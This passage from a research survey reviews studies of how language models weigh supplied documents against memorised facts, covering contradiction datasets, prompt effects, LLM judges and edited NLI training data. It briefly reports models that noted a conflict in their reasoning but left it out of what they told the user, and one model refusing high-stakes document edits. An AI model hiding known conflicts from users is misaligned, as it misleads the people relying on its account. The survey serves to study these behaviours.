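Most of the other replies gave only one answer. The instruction raised Llama 3's score from 13.3% to 60.0% on explicit contradictions, but only from 5.9% to 17.6% on implicit ones, apparently an increase from one item to three. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether the passages contradicted each other, it found about 88% of the contradictions. But it also reported contradictions in more than half of the pairs the researchers had edited to agree, so the 88% is weak evidence that it can tell contradictory passages from consistent ones.

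Hou and colleagues report that swapping the two passages made little difference, although order had large effects in the tests of Xie and colleagues and in ConflictBank. Hou and colleagues' scoring may explain the discrepancy. It counts a reply with only one of the two answers as partially correct, whichever answer it is, so a preference for the last passage would not change the score.

WikiContradict is less informative about what models remember. Most models train on Wikipedia, usually without the contradiction tags, so a model may have learned both answers. Between 38% and 60% of closed-book replies matched at least one of the two answers, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models' knowledge overlaps with Wikipedia. However, 53% of the questions are yes-or-no according to the paper's table (its text implies 39%), and any definite reply to such a question matches one of the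 passages.

### Opposed web pages and fact-checks

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built the ConflictingQA dataset from contradictions on the open web. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They turned each question into a statement for and a statement against, searched Google for both, and kept up to 20 results per search. Two language models labelled the side each page took, and the researchers dropped pages on which the labels differed. They then cut each remaining page to its most relevant 512 tokens. The version for testing Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 of these extracts. Sun and colleagues, who call the dataset ConflictQA, use it and WikiContradict as sources of real and therefore plausible contradictions.

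The tested model receives one extract from each side and answers yes or no. The win rate of an extract *e* that supports "yes" is

WR(e) = (1/n) · Σ [the model answers "yes" when given e and e′]

where the sum runs over the *n* pairings of *e* with an opposing extract e′, in both orders, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An extract that meets five opponents takes part in ten pairings, and if the model sides with it in seven, its win rate is 70%.

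A text's relevance to the question affected its win rate far more than its style did. An opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while scientific references had a neutral or negative effect. The models were instructed to use only the text, so this experiment tests how they choose between texts and was not meant to measure memory. It still suggests a problem for tests of memory, because generated counter-evidence addresses one question directly, and a model may accept it for that reason, however firm its memory is.

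DRUID, a collection by Hagström and colleagues (2025), pairs claims with evidence that a real search would return, including articles by fact-checkers. According to Augenstein, one of its creators, the evidence rarely conflicted with a model's memory, and models rejected the context less often than synthetic tests suggest. Models made more use of fact-checkers' articles and of evidence published after the claim, and followed long texts less closely. No single feature predicted when a model would fail to use the evidence.

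Augenstein suggests that fact-checkers' articles did well because their language is assertive and direct. But Jeripity Venkata cites the same study as finding a near-zero correlation between assertive framing and use of the context. Another possible explanation is relevance, since a fact-check discusses the exact claim in question. This would fit the results of Wan and colleagues.

### Real documents that correct a wrong answer

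Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, keep the text intact and choose the questions instead. They use six existing question sets in which each question comes with a real passage containing the answer, and proceed in three stages:

1. The model answers each question without the passage.
2. The researchers drop the questions it answered correctly. They also drop those where an NLI model finds that the passage entails the model's answer, because such an answer may be merely vague or one of several correct ones.
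3. The model answers the remaining questions with the passage.

For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the correct answer, given in the passage, is cholera. After the second stage, between 2,555 and 7,007 questions per set remained for Llama2-7B.

The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Llama2-7B did so for 0.4% to 3.4% of the questions, depending on the set, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B for 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, Llama2-7B gave the correct answer 77.0% of the time and its original answer 1.6% of the time, which gives a memorisation ratio of about 2%. Not all of the remaining replies were real errors. The researchers read about 100 of Mixtral's on Natural Questions and found that 42 only had the wrong format and 23 were correct.

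Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant problem in practice, which contrasts with the results of Longpre and colleagues. Scoring explains some of the difference. When Kortukov and colleagues switched to exact match and removed their filters, one of the 7B models appeared to keep between 2.1% and 9.2% of its answers. The choice of questions probably explains more, because a wrong closed-book answer is often a guess, and a model should give up a guess more easily than a fact it has learned well. The results are therefore good evidence that documents can correct errors, but they don't show how likely a model is to keep a correct answer when given a false document.

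### When the wrong answer is also in the passage

In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the passage. One question was about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. Without the passage, the model answered Beyoncé. The passage names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all passages, depending on the question set, but in 32% to 88% of those where the model kept it. The model was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its answer if the passage contained it. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias and suggest that what a model has memorised interferes with its reading.

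The same pattern can arise by accident. Suppose a model never uses its memory when it has a passage, but picks a wrong performer from the text 10% of the time. It answers 200 questions like the one about the Super Bowl, each with a passage that names one headliner and two guests.

| Closed-book answer | Wrong answers with the passage | Of these, same as the closed-book answer |
|---|---|---|
| A guest in the passage, such as Beyoncé (100 questions) | 10 | about 5 |
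| Someone not in the passage, such as Madonna (100 questions) | 10 | 0 |

The model seems to keep its answer 5% of the time in the first group and never in the second, a gap about as large as some of the real ones. But its memory did not affect how it read the passages. The gap appears because a model that misreads a passage can repeat a wrong answer only if the passage contains it.

Kortukov and colleagues tried two interventions. First, they masked the wrong answer in the passage by replacing its first token with a space. Models then kept that answer less often, by up to 1.8 percentage points, but in most cases they did not become more accurate. They gave other wrong answers instead, just as a careless reader who could no longer pick Beyoncé might pick Bruno Mars. The researchers suspect that limited reading ability is part of the cause.

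They also added the wrong answer to passages, after the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, this raised the share of kept answers from 0.4% to 12.0% for Llama2-7B. The average increase over all six sets was 7.9 points for this model and 4.8 for the 70B version. These effects are larger, but the models might sometimes answer with any plausible name placed just before the question. In one example, the question asks for a radio station and the added text is "talkSPORT", the model's closed-book answer. Adding a different station to the same passage would show how much of the effect depends on the model's memory.

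Some of the effect may well be real. When a model keeps an answer that appears nowhere in the passage, the answer must have come from memory, so careless reading cannot explain it. The question matters in practice because a page with a new answer often mentions the old one as history. For questions whose answers change over time, the researchers found the closed-book answers of four models on 23% to 33% of the web pages that also gave the current answer.

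### Facts that changed in 2025

*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) takes its contradictions from real changes in facts but uses passages written by a model. Its WikiRecentChanges collection, built from a copy of Wikidata made on 3 December 2025, contains about 2,350 facts with a date in 2025, such as an athlete's new team, and 2,381 facts of a kind that should be stable, such as a birthplace. For each fact, Qwen3-14B wrote a true passage, paraphrased from Wikipedia, and a false one supporting a similar but invented answer. The collection can be regenerated from a newer copy of Wikidata as newer models learn these facts.

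The researchers tested eight open models, seven of which had training data ending before 2025. Without a passage, the models they list answered 34% to 57% of the stable questions correctly, but only 4% to 12% of the changed ones. Ideally, a model would accept a true passage about a changed fact and reject a false one about a stable fact. The researchers prompted the models to evaluate the passage critically and not to use it merely because it was there. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models gave the passage's answer.

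| Model | Changed fact, true passage | Stable fact, false passage | Stable fact the model knew, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.9 | 81.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 87.2 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 58.6 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | 57.8 | 43.0 |

Seven of the eight models followed the false passages about stable facts more often than the true passages about changed facts. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It accepted 43.0% of the false passages about stable facts when it knew the facts and 77.4% when it did not. These figures do not support Wallat and colleagues' own claim that knowing the answer had little effect on whether a model accepted a passage.

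They also had a language model read the reasoning that six of the models wrote before answering. GPT-OSS-120B used whether the fact could change to judge the passage in about 20% of its reasoning traces on changed facts and almost never in those on stable facts. The 20% rose to about 60% when the prompt included the current date, the model's training cutoff and an instruction to consider whether the answer would change over time. The model's acceptance of true updates rose from 63.7% to 74.5%, and the dates alone produced most of that gain. Its acceptance of false passages about stable facts barely changed, from 57.8% to 57.5%.

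Some items do not fit their category. Awards make up 441 of the changed facts, but a new award does not make the old one false, the same problem as with Anne Hathaway's prizes in ConflictBank. The stable facts include political parties and citizenships, which people can change.

### Popularity, changeability and uncertainty

These collections can also help predict which answers a model will keep when the text it is given contradicts them. One possible predictor is the fact's popularity, since a well-known fact probably appears more often in the model's training data. Others are how likely the fact is to change and how uncertain the model is about its own answer.

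DYNAMICQA covers static, temporal and disputable facts, and measures a fact's changeability by its number of edits on Wikidata. Each question comes with a passage that supports a different answer. The coherent persuasion score measures how far the passage shifts the model's answers, and a small shift indicates resistance. Jeripity Venkata cites correlations of −0.27 for changeability, −0.10 for popularity and 0.003 for semantic entropy, the measure of uncertainty. He describes them as correlations with resistance, but the minus signs match Augenstein's account only if they are correlations with persuasion, which would mean that changeable and popular facts were both harder to dislodge. The strongest correlation, −0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

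His own study of PopQA questions produced a different ranking. In a regression on whether models switched to the new answer, the coefficient was −0.92 for page views and +0.02 for Wikidata edits. The two predictors were uncorrelated (−0.002), so overlap with page views does not explain the near-zero coefficient for edits. The 95% confidence interval for edits runs from −0.27 to +0.31, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

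The two studies agree that popularity makes a fact harder to dislodge and disagree only about edits. Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement to the choice of facts, since PopQA's are mostly stable and edits to their entries rarely reflect real changes. This is plausible, but nobody has separated it from the other differences between the studies. For example, he counted edits to whole entries, and he recorded whether a model switched after first committing to an answer, while DYNAMICQA measured a shift in probabilities. Counting edits to individual facts, in a sample with both stable and changeable ones, would help settle this.

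WikiRecentChanges includes both changed and stable facts, but its results give little support for a general effect of changeability. When the passage was false, the rates at which seven of the eight models gave its answer differed by no more than roughly five percentage points between changed and stable facts. GPT-OSS-20B gave the passage's answer less often for changed facts (44.7%) than for stable ones (58.6%). It also gave its closed-book answer less often for changed facts (10.4% against 36.1%), so a return to memorized answers doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the passages about changed facts describe 2025, and most of the models have no information about that year that could conflict with a false passage.

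The evidence on uncertainty is also mixed. Semantic entropy had no predictive value in DYNAMICQA, but Li and colleagues found that every model they tested changed its firmer answers less often. They measured firmness by rewording the question, whereas semantic entropy is calculated from repeated answers to one wording. A model can give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another, so a fact may be uncertain by one measure and not by the other. The correctness of the model's first answer is a cruder indicator. Jeripity Venkata found that Llama 4 Maverick switched on 83.0% of the questions it had first answered wrongly and 56.6% of those it had answered correctly, but found no clear difference for the other four models.

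### The cost of natural text

An experimenter who swaps a name knows exactly what changed. Two web pages that disagree about aspartame also differ in length, vocabulary, date and relevance, and any of these differences could determine the model's answer. Wallat and colleagues avoided this problem by having one model write both passages. They decided against using Wikipedia pages as the true passages because real pages and short generated ones differ too much in style and length. The generated passages are comparable, but they aren't samples of what a search engine returns.

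Researchers also can't control how plausible a natural contradiction is. An editor's mistake about the number of monks is easy to believe, and so is a correction to a guess about Tesla's illness. Natural collections therefore contain few absurd claims, so researchers can't use them to find the point at which a model starts to reject a text. To test implausible claims too, Sun and colleagues keep the real contradiction as the plausible version and have a language model rewrite the passage into an implausible one.

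It is also harder to know what the model was trained on. The passages Kortukov and colleagues used come from public question sets released between 2016 and 2019, so they may have been in its training data. If a model answers correctly once the passage is present, it might be recalling the passage rather than reading it. Facts from after the training cutoff reduce this risk, but some changes are announced in advance, which may be why models could answer a few of the 2025 questions without help.

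Tests that use only the questions a model gets wrong shrink as models improve. Of 7,785 questions in the TriviaQA set, 2,555 remained for Llama2-7B and only 766 for GPT-3.5. Mistakes in the answer key then matter more, because a model that is right where the key is wrong will seem to repeat an error. Kortukov and colleagues read a sample of Mixtral's replies and found 13 correct answers that the key marked wrong.

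## How the task and the conversation change which source wins

The same false sentence can determine a model's answer under one instruction and have almost no effect under another. Zhou and colleagues saw a version of this when GPT-3.5 followed swapped names far more often if asked for Bob's opinion. Later studies vary the task more systematically, and some have the model state its own answer before it sees the contradiction.

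### One contradiction in five tasks

Sun and colleagues start from an answer that the tested model has accepted in yes-or-no prompts. In their main example, the accepted answer is that boulders ejected from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage can then support this answer, contradict it plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves) or contradict it implausibly (tiny aliens made them at a dance party). A claim counts as plausible if it fits common sense and knowledge of the world and does not violate basic logic.

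The researchers put these passages into five tasks. The table shows what a model should answer when the passage is the one about gravity.

| Task | What the model receives | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The passage, with an instruction to copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about gravity |
| Context only | The passage, with an instruction to use nothing else | Gravity |
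| Memory only | The passage, with an instruction to ignore it | Boulders |
| Both sources | The passage, with an instruction to combine it with the model's own knowledge | Both |
| Retrieval | One passage for each answer, with an instruction to reflect both | Both |

On the memory-only task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose its recorded answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer. The rate fell to 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and to 33.7% with a plausible one, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On the context-only task, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. GPT-5.2 therefore often used a passage it was told to ignore, and sometimes didn't follow one it was told to follow.

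The open models had similar problems. The table gives their accuracy in percent with agreeing, plausible and implausible passages, in that order.

| Model | Context only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 / 28.5 / 38.2 | 62.6 / 18.4 / 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 / 48.9 / 55.1 | 55.7 / 11.9 / 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 / 16.0 / 4.8 | 57.5 / 31.6 / 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 / 47.2 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 48.5 / 62.5 |
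| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 / 70.2 / 41.6 | 76.7 / 25.7 / 48.4 |

On the memory-only task, plausible contradictions hurt performance more than implausible ones in every model. On the context-only task, three of the open models did worse with implausible passages than with plausible ones, and the other two did better. Sun and colleagues call GPT-5.2's gap of 31 points the largest, but the gap for Qwen2.5-14B is about 46.

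Conflict had little effect on extraction. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 75.1 with agreeing passages, 71.4 with plausible contradictions and 80.4 with implausible ones. The models could apparently find the sentence that contradicted what they had learned, but had trouble using it to answer a question.

### How firm the task results are

The effect of plausibility is hard to isolate because the passages also differ in other ways. The plausible ones come from Wikipedia and the web, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones and was told to remove any explanation found in the original. One example in its prompt has the United States Navy adopting a torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed. A model may reject such a passage because it is absurd or because it offers no reasons.

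The plausible answers are also genuine alternatives, so a model with only a weak preference for fishing as the main occupation in Kodimunai could reasonably change its answer after reading that many residents work in IT and medicine. To address this, Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions that a model answered perfectly when the passage agreed with it. The columns of published results look like running averages. One row for OLMo2-7B reads 100, 50, 33.3 and 25, which is what averaging each column with the earlier ones would give if every value after the first were zero. As published, the figures seem to reverse the main result, with Qwen2.5-7B's memory-only accuracy at 75.6% for plausible contradictions and 59.2% for implausible ones. Undoing the averaging gives about 51% and 60%, close to its results on the full set. The check does not rule out weak beliefs, because the agreeing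 passage was in the prompt and may have supplied the answer.

Another check varied the wording of the instruction for two models, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The researchers report that the relative trends held, but for Mistral-7B they held on the memory-only task and not on the context-only task. With the neutral wording, its context-only accuracy rose from 44.8% for agreeing passages to 57.5% for plausible contradictions, whereas in the main experiment it fell from 65.3% to 28.5%. The memory-only result is therefore more dependable.

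The scores on the tasks that call for both answers need a different reading. Sun and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen options that are correct) with recall (the share of correct options that the model chose):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A model that names only one of the two expected answers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. On the retrieval task, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 with plausible contradictions and 66.6 with implausible ones, so it could have earned either score without naming both answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.2 with plausible contradictions but chose exactly the two right options only 1.3% of the time.

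### Adding reasons or repeating the passage

Sun and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons makes a contradiction more effective. They had GPT-4o expand each plausible passage with an argument for its answer. For Kodimunai, it added that education had improved and that nearby cities offered professional jobs.

The reasons made models rely more on the passage, whether or not the task required it. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the context-only task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the memory-only task. Memory-only accuracy fell in all five open models, and context-only accuracy rose in four.

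Since reasons also make a passage longer, the researchers repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the expanded one. Repetition helped on the context-only task about as much as adding reasons did, or more, and did less harm on the memory-only task. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that paraphrased repetition moved GPT-4 away from its original answer more than new details did.

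Repetition also shifted the remaining errors toward the contradicting answer. On the retrieval task, the share of errors in which a model gave only the contradicting answer rose from 23.1% to 48.1%, while the share with only the original answer fell from 37.4% to 14.6%. A model that favors the majority answer, as the models tested by Xie and colleagues mostly did, would behave this way, because there were several copies of one passage and only one of the other.

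### Answering before the contradiction arrives

The history of a conversation can matter as well as the instruction. Jeripity Venkata expects the quality of a contradicting text to matter most when the text appears alone. If the text competes with an answer the model has already given, he expects the outcome to depend mainly on how well known the fact is. If the task specifies which source to use, he expects the task itself to dominate. He proposes this to explain why older studies disagree. But he places the main results of Longpre and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues in the first situation, so text quality would have to explain why they differ, and his own experiments did not vary text quality.

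He made 9,970 calls to five models, using a single false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" as the contradicting text.

| Condition | Prompt | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | 2,250 |
| Lone contradiction | The false sentence and the question | 2,250 |
| Reminder | "You said", the model's closed-book answer, the false sentence and the question | 2,250 |
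| Conversation | The question and the model's answer as earlier turns, then "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again | 2,220 |
| Specified source | An instruction to use only the document or only the model's own knowledge, with the false sentence and the question | 1,000 |

The next table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the false answer in the middle three conditions.

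| Model | Lone contradiction | Reminder | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that a real earlier answer creates competition that a reminder does not, at least in Claude and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's fall to 53.4% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because only about 21% of its replies in the conversation kept its original answer and 25.5% gave neither answer.

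The design does not isolate the effect of commitment to an earlier answer, because the conversation prompt also includes a notice that a source disagrees. The notice could make a model less likely to accept the new sentence, or more likely to accept it as an update. The prompt also repeats the question, which might lead a model to treat its first answer as wrong. Separating these effects would require testing a conversation that omits the notice, and a prompt that includes the notice but no earlier answer.

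Other experiments test the influence of a model's earlier answer by hiding it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models received advice after answering. They changed their minds 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when they could not. When the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one, models abandoned it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for their own answer in the matching condition. Copying whatever answer is visible therefore does not explain the effect.

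The effect varies widely between models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) put model agents under pressure from a majority that disagreed with them. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not, but a Llama model gave in less often when its answer was hidden. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models were more likely to adopt a moral position when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgement, though the tendency was much weaker in newer models. Commitment probably contributed to the drop for Claude and GPT-5.5, but these results don't show how much.

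### Memory or obedience

The largest differences in Jeripity Venkata's study come from instructions to use a particular source. When he told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer in a reported 100% of cases. When he told them to use their own knowledge, the rates were 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

These rates seem to leave out replies that matched neither answer. A breakdown by page views implies that Gemini gave the false answer to 6 of the 100 questions. Its rate of 11.8% is 6 out of 51, so about half of its replies must have matched neither answer. The same calculation gives about 34 such replies for Claude. The 92.4% rate at which Claude returned to its trained answer therefore applies only to the other 66 or so replies, or about 61 of the 100 questions.

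A model can also avoid the false answer without remembering the right one, because the own-knowledge prompt includes a warning that the document may contain errors and an instruction not to use it. A model that ignores the instruction will look as if its memory were weak. Behaviour under this instruction can also differ greatly from a model's default. Gemini almost always accepted the false sentence in conversation, even after giving its own answer, but rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge.

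*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) helps to separate memory from obedience because it identifies the questions a model could answer without a passage. The questions concern dated news events, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false passage for each. The researchers kept the passages fixed and changed the prompt. One prompt told the model to give the answer it believed correct if the sources disagreed. Another told it to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. A third warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge.

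The table shows how often, in percent, models gave the false answer about events from before their training cutoffs. The three figures are for the belief, checking and warning prompts, in that order. (The middle figure adds the published change to the first.)

| Model | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9 / 82.3 / 13.8 | 53.8 / 94.9 / 44.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1 / 70.4 / 12.9 | 76.4 / 90.3 / 54.1 |
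| DeepSeek V3 | 63.2 / 79.6 / 29.8 | 91.6 / 91.9 / 68.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0 / 82.3 / 47.8 | 92.8 / 91.9 / 82.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1 / 89.0 / 53.5 | 94.0 / 95.5 / 84.5 |

The warning lowered the rate even on questions that the models could not answer correctly. GPT-5.1's rate fell by 22.3 points on those questions and by 20.3 on the ones it could answer. Some models may have learned a wrong answer that competed with the passage, so memory could still have contributed. But a general tendency to rely less on the text is the simpler explanation for much of the drop, and Jeripity Venkata's own-knowledge condition probably produced that tendency too.

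Models gave the passage's false answer more often under the checking prompt than under the belief prompt. When asked whom Joe Biden had picked as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra under the belief prompt, but gave the passage's false answer, Julian Castro, under the checking prompt. The reason seems to be the rule about which source to prefer. On 902 questions about later events, Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told models to prefer the passage without checking it, and all five models gave the false answer about 97% of the time. Adding a check reduced this by 17.5 percentage points for Llama but only 1.8 for o4-mini. The prompts also differ in other wording, so these reductions can't be attributed to the check alone.

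The checking prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages about earlier events, from 92.3% under the belief prompt to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Under the checking prompt, it rejected the true passage and accepted the false one on 186 questions, although it had answered correctly with both under the belief prompt. The warning prompt changed accuracy on true passages about these events by less than one percentage point in every model.

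Another prompt told o4-mini to decide on its own answer silently before comparing it with the passage. On the 902 questions about events after its cutoff, it gave the false answer 84.1% of the time, slightly more than the 82.3% under the belief prompt. This is weak evidence that committing to an answer first makes no difference, because o4-mini could answer only about 10% of such questions without a passage and so usually had no correct answer to keep.

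### Why the context-only results differ

When told to use only the document, the models Jeripity Venkata tested always followed its false sentence, except in replies that matched neither answer. Every model Sun and colleagues tested was less accurate when the passage contradicted its memory.

Plausibility explains some of the difference. GPT-5.2's 31-point drop was on implausible passages, while Jeripity Venkata's sentences replace the correct answer with another of the same kind, such as one director with another. A few of these sentences are still absurd, such as one that says an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. But plausibility cannot explain all of the difference, because plausible passages also lowered the open models' accuracy in Sun and colleagues' main experiment.

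How directly a passage answers the question may matter more than its length, since repeating a passage improved context-only accuracy. "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" repeats the wording of the question and needs no interpretation, while an ordinary passage often requires an inference. In the free-text test of Lai and Huang, six models told to use only a news-style passage gave its false answer 88.5% to 95.0% of the time. Those questions concerned events after training, so memory rarely conflicted with the passage. The remaining 5% to 12% of responses therefore probably had other causes, such as the model judging the evidence insufficient.

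The answer format probably matters too, since multiple choice displays the original answer, whereas the models in Jeripity Venkata's study had to generate one. Some models also had trouble with the format or the questions even without a conflict. OLMo2-13B chose the right option only 25.9% of the time when the passage agreed with its belief.

Still, models can depart from a text even when they aren't shown answer options. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model faithfully reported 66.7% of documents that made a conflicting claim in an institutional style, 32.3 percentage points below its rate for documents that made a confirming claim. When the model reasoned step by step, the figure was 10.3%, and it often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. Directness therefore seems to be the best explanation for the perfect scores, with plausibility and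 format contributing. The two studies tested different models, so a proper comparison would give one model both kinds of text in both formats.

### Editing a document instead of answering a question

People often ask a model to work on a document without asking whether it is true. Luo and colleagues tested this situation with more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B). They used 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and generated documents supporting a wrong answer.

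One document is about a young man with a stab wound to the chest. It wrongly recommends draining the chest cavity, when the correct treatment is to drain fluid from around the heart. The user wants to expand personal study notes in the low-stakes version and to update an emergency department's protocol in the high-stakes version.

Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 carried out fewer of the high-stakes requests than of the low-stakes ones. GPT-5.4 tended to do the work and correct the false claim, while Claude tended to refuse but was less likely to flag the problem when it did comply. The stakes made little difference to how often models flagged a conflict.

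Models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. This agrees with the memory-only results of Sun and colleagues, although the relationship is partly a result of how plausibility was measured. The plausibility ratings came from the tested models, and a model that misses an error will tend to rate the document as plausible and leave the error unflagged.

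In a separate multiple-choice test, the models usually chose the document's answer, except on one older set of overtly false claims. They flagged the conflict in only about a third of their replies. Gemini and the two open models, DeepSeek and Qwen, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. Counting only the final answers would therefore miss conflicts that a model mentioned only in its reasoning.

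### Models as judges

Researchers often have a language model grade free-text answers against a reference answer. The judge should then follow the reference even if it disagrees with the judge's memory, which makes grading a context-only task. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 answers, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and 0.79 on average between GPT-4o and a person. In one disagreement, the reference answer to whether a toothache can be treated at home was "Yes". The tested model also answered yes, but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

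That example suggests that the judge's own knowledge affected the grade, but the sample is only 50 answers, and the researchers report no comparison with answers free of conflict. They also suggest that stronger models may be worse judges, citing GPT-5.2's steep drop on the memory-only task. But that drop shows GPT-5.2 following the supplied text too readily, while a biased judge follows it too little, so the context-only gap is more relevant evidence.

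*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests this more directly by swapping the reference answers for ones that contradict the judges' knowledge. Across four datasets, even strong judges often failed to grade by the swapped reference in otherwise trivial cases, and larger models had the problem too.

The choice of judge can change how large a conflict effect appears. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data about Czech and Slovak topics into text. The researchers chose Kimi K3 as the main judge for its agreement with human graders. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true data. The difference was three to four times as large with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge.

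## Altering statements in natural language inference tests

An NLI test needs no judge because each answer is one of two or three labels. But a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Small edits to the premise or hypothesis can expose this, as long as the edits don't themselves reveal the label.

### Hypotheses that give away the label

Bowman and colleagues had people write the hypotheses for their collection, SNLI, and the writers often relied on the same ideas. For example, when they needed a sentence that was false of a photo, many wrote that nobody was there or that someone was asleep. In the large part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak (2025) examine in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, 93% of uses of "Nobody" and 84% of uses of "sleeping" are in contradictions.

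A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier that never sees the premise. It should do no better than chance, because the label depends on the premise. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, cite several 2018 studies in which such classifiers scored up to 35 percentage points above chance.

One remedy is to edit an item just enough to change its label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example in which a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this. If "drinking" replaces "eating", the label becomes contradiction. (Children can eat and drink at the same meal, so even this label depends on a convention.)

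Only edits to the premise can guarantee that a model has to read it. If the researchers change the premise and keep the hypothesis, a classifier that ignores the premise gives the same answer twice, and one of the two must be wrong. If they change only the hypothesis, such a classifier could get both right, for instance because "drinking" is common in contradictions.

Researchers call such edited items contrast sets when they use them for testing. Gardner and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 and had specialists write the items by hand, which took one to three minutes per item according to Huang and colleagues. Researchers also use similar pairs, called counterfactually augmented data, for training. Kaushik and colleagues created this kind of data for NLI by paying people to edit either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI items.

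### Training on edited pairs

Huang and colleagues tested whether training on edited pairs teaches a model to ignore giveaways, which it should do because the unchanged words appear under both labels. They trained the language model RoBERTa to classify sentence pairs, using either 8,300 original and edited items or 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, and tested both versions on MNLI, a collection with more varied text. The edited items gave no advantage, and they made the model worse at handling hypotheses that ended in "and false is not true", a phrase that adds a negation without changing the meaning. The researchers suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

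Joshi and He explain how the method can fail. A simple classifier might weight each word *w* by

log [ p(w | entailment) / p(w | contradiction) ]

In the pizza pair, every word except "eating" and "drinking" occurs once under each label, so its weight is log 1 = 0. The classifier learns to use only the verb. If the next hypothesis is about three children eating something, the classifier still predicts "entailment", although the premise is about two.

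RoBERTa showed a similar pattern. After training on pairs in which the editor had only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that involved negation. A version trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 74.9% and 69.3% respectively. Joshi and He also analyse a simplified linear model, in which editing only some of the useful features does worse than editing none if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal (measured by the squared size of their effect).

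More varied edits seem to help. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, had GPT-3 rewrite parts of the premise and used another NLI model to filter the results. Smaller models trained with about 75,000 of these edited examples did 6 percentage points better on average across seven robustness tests. The earlier failures may therefore be due to narrow edits rather than a flaw in training on edited pairs, but changing the labels isn't enough to ensure that such pairs improve a model.

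### Five edits to one statement

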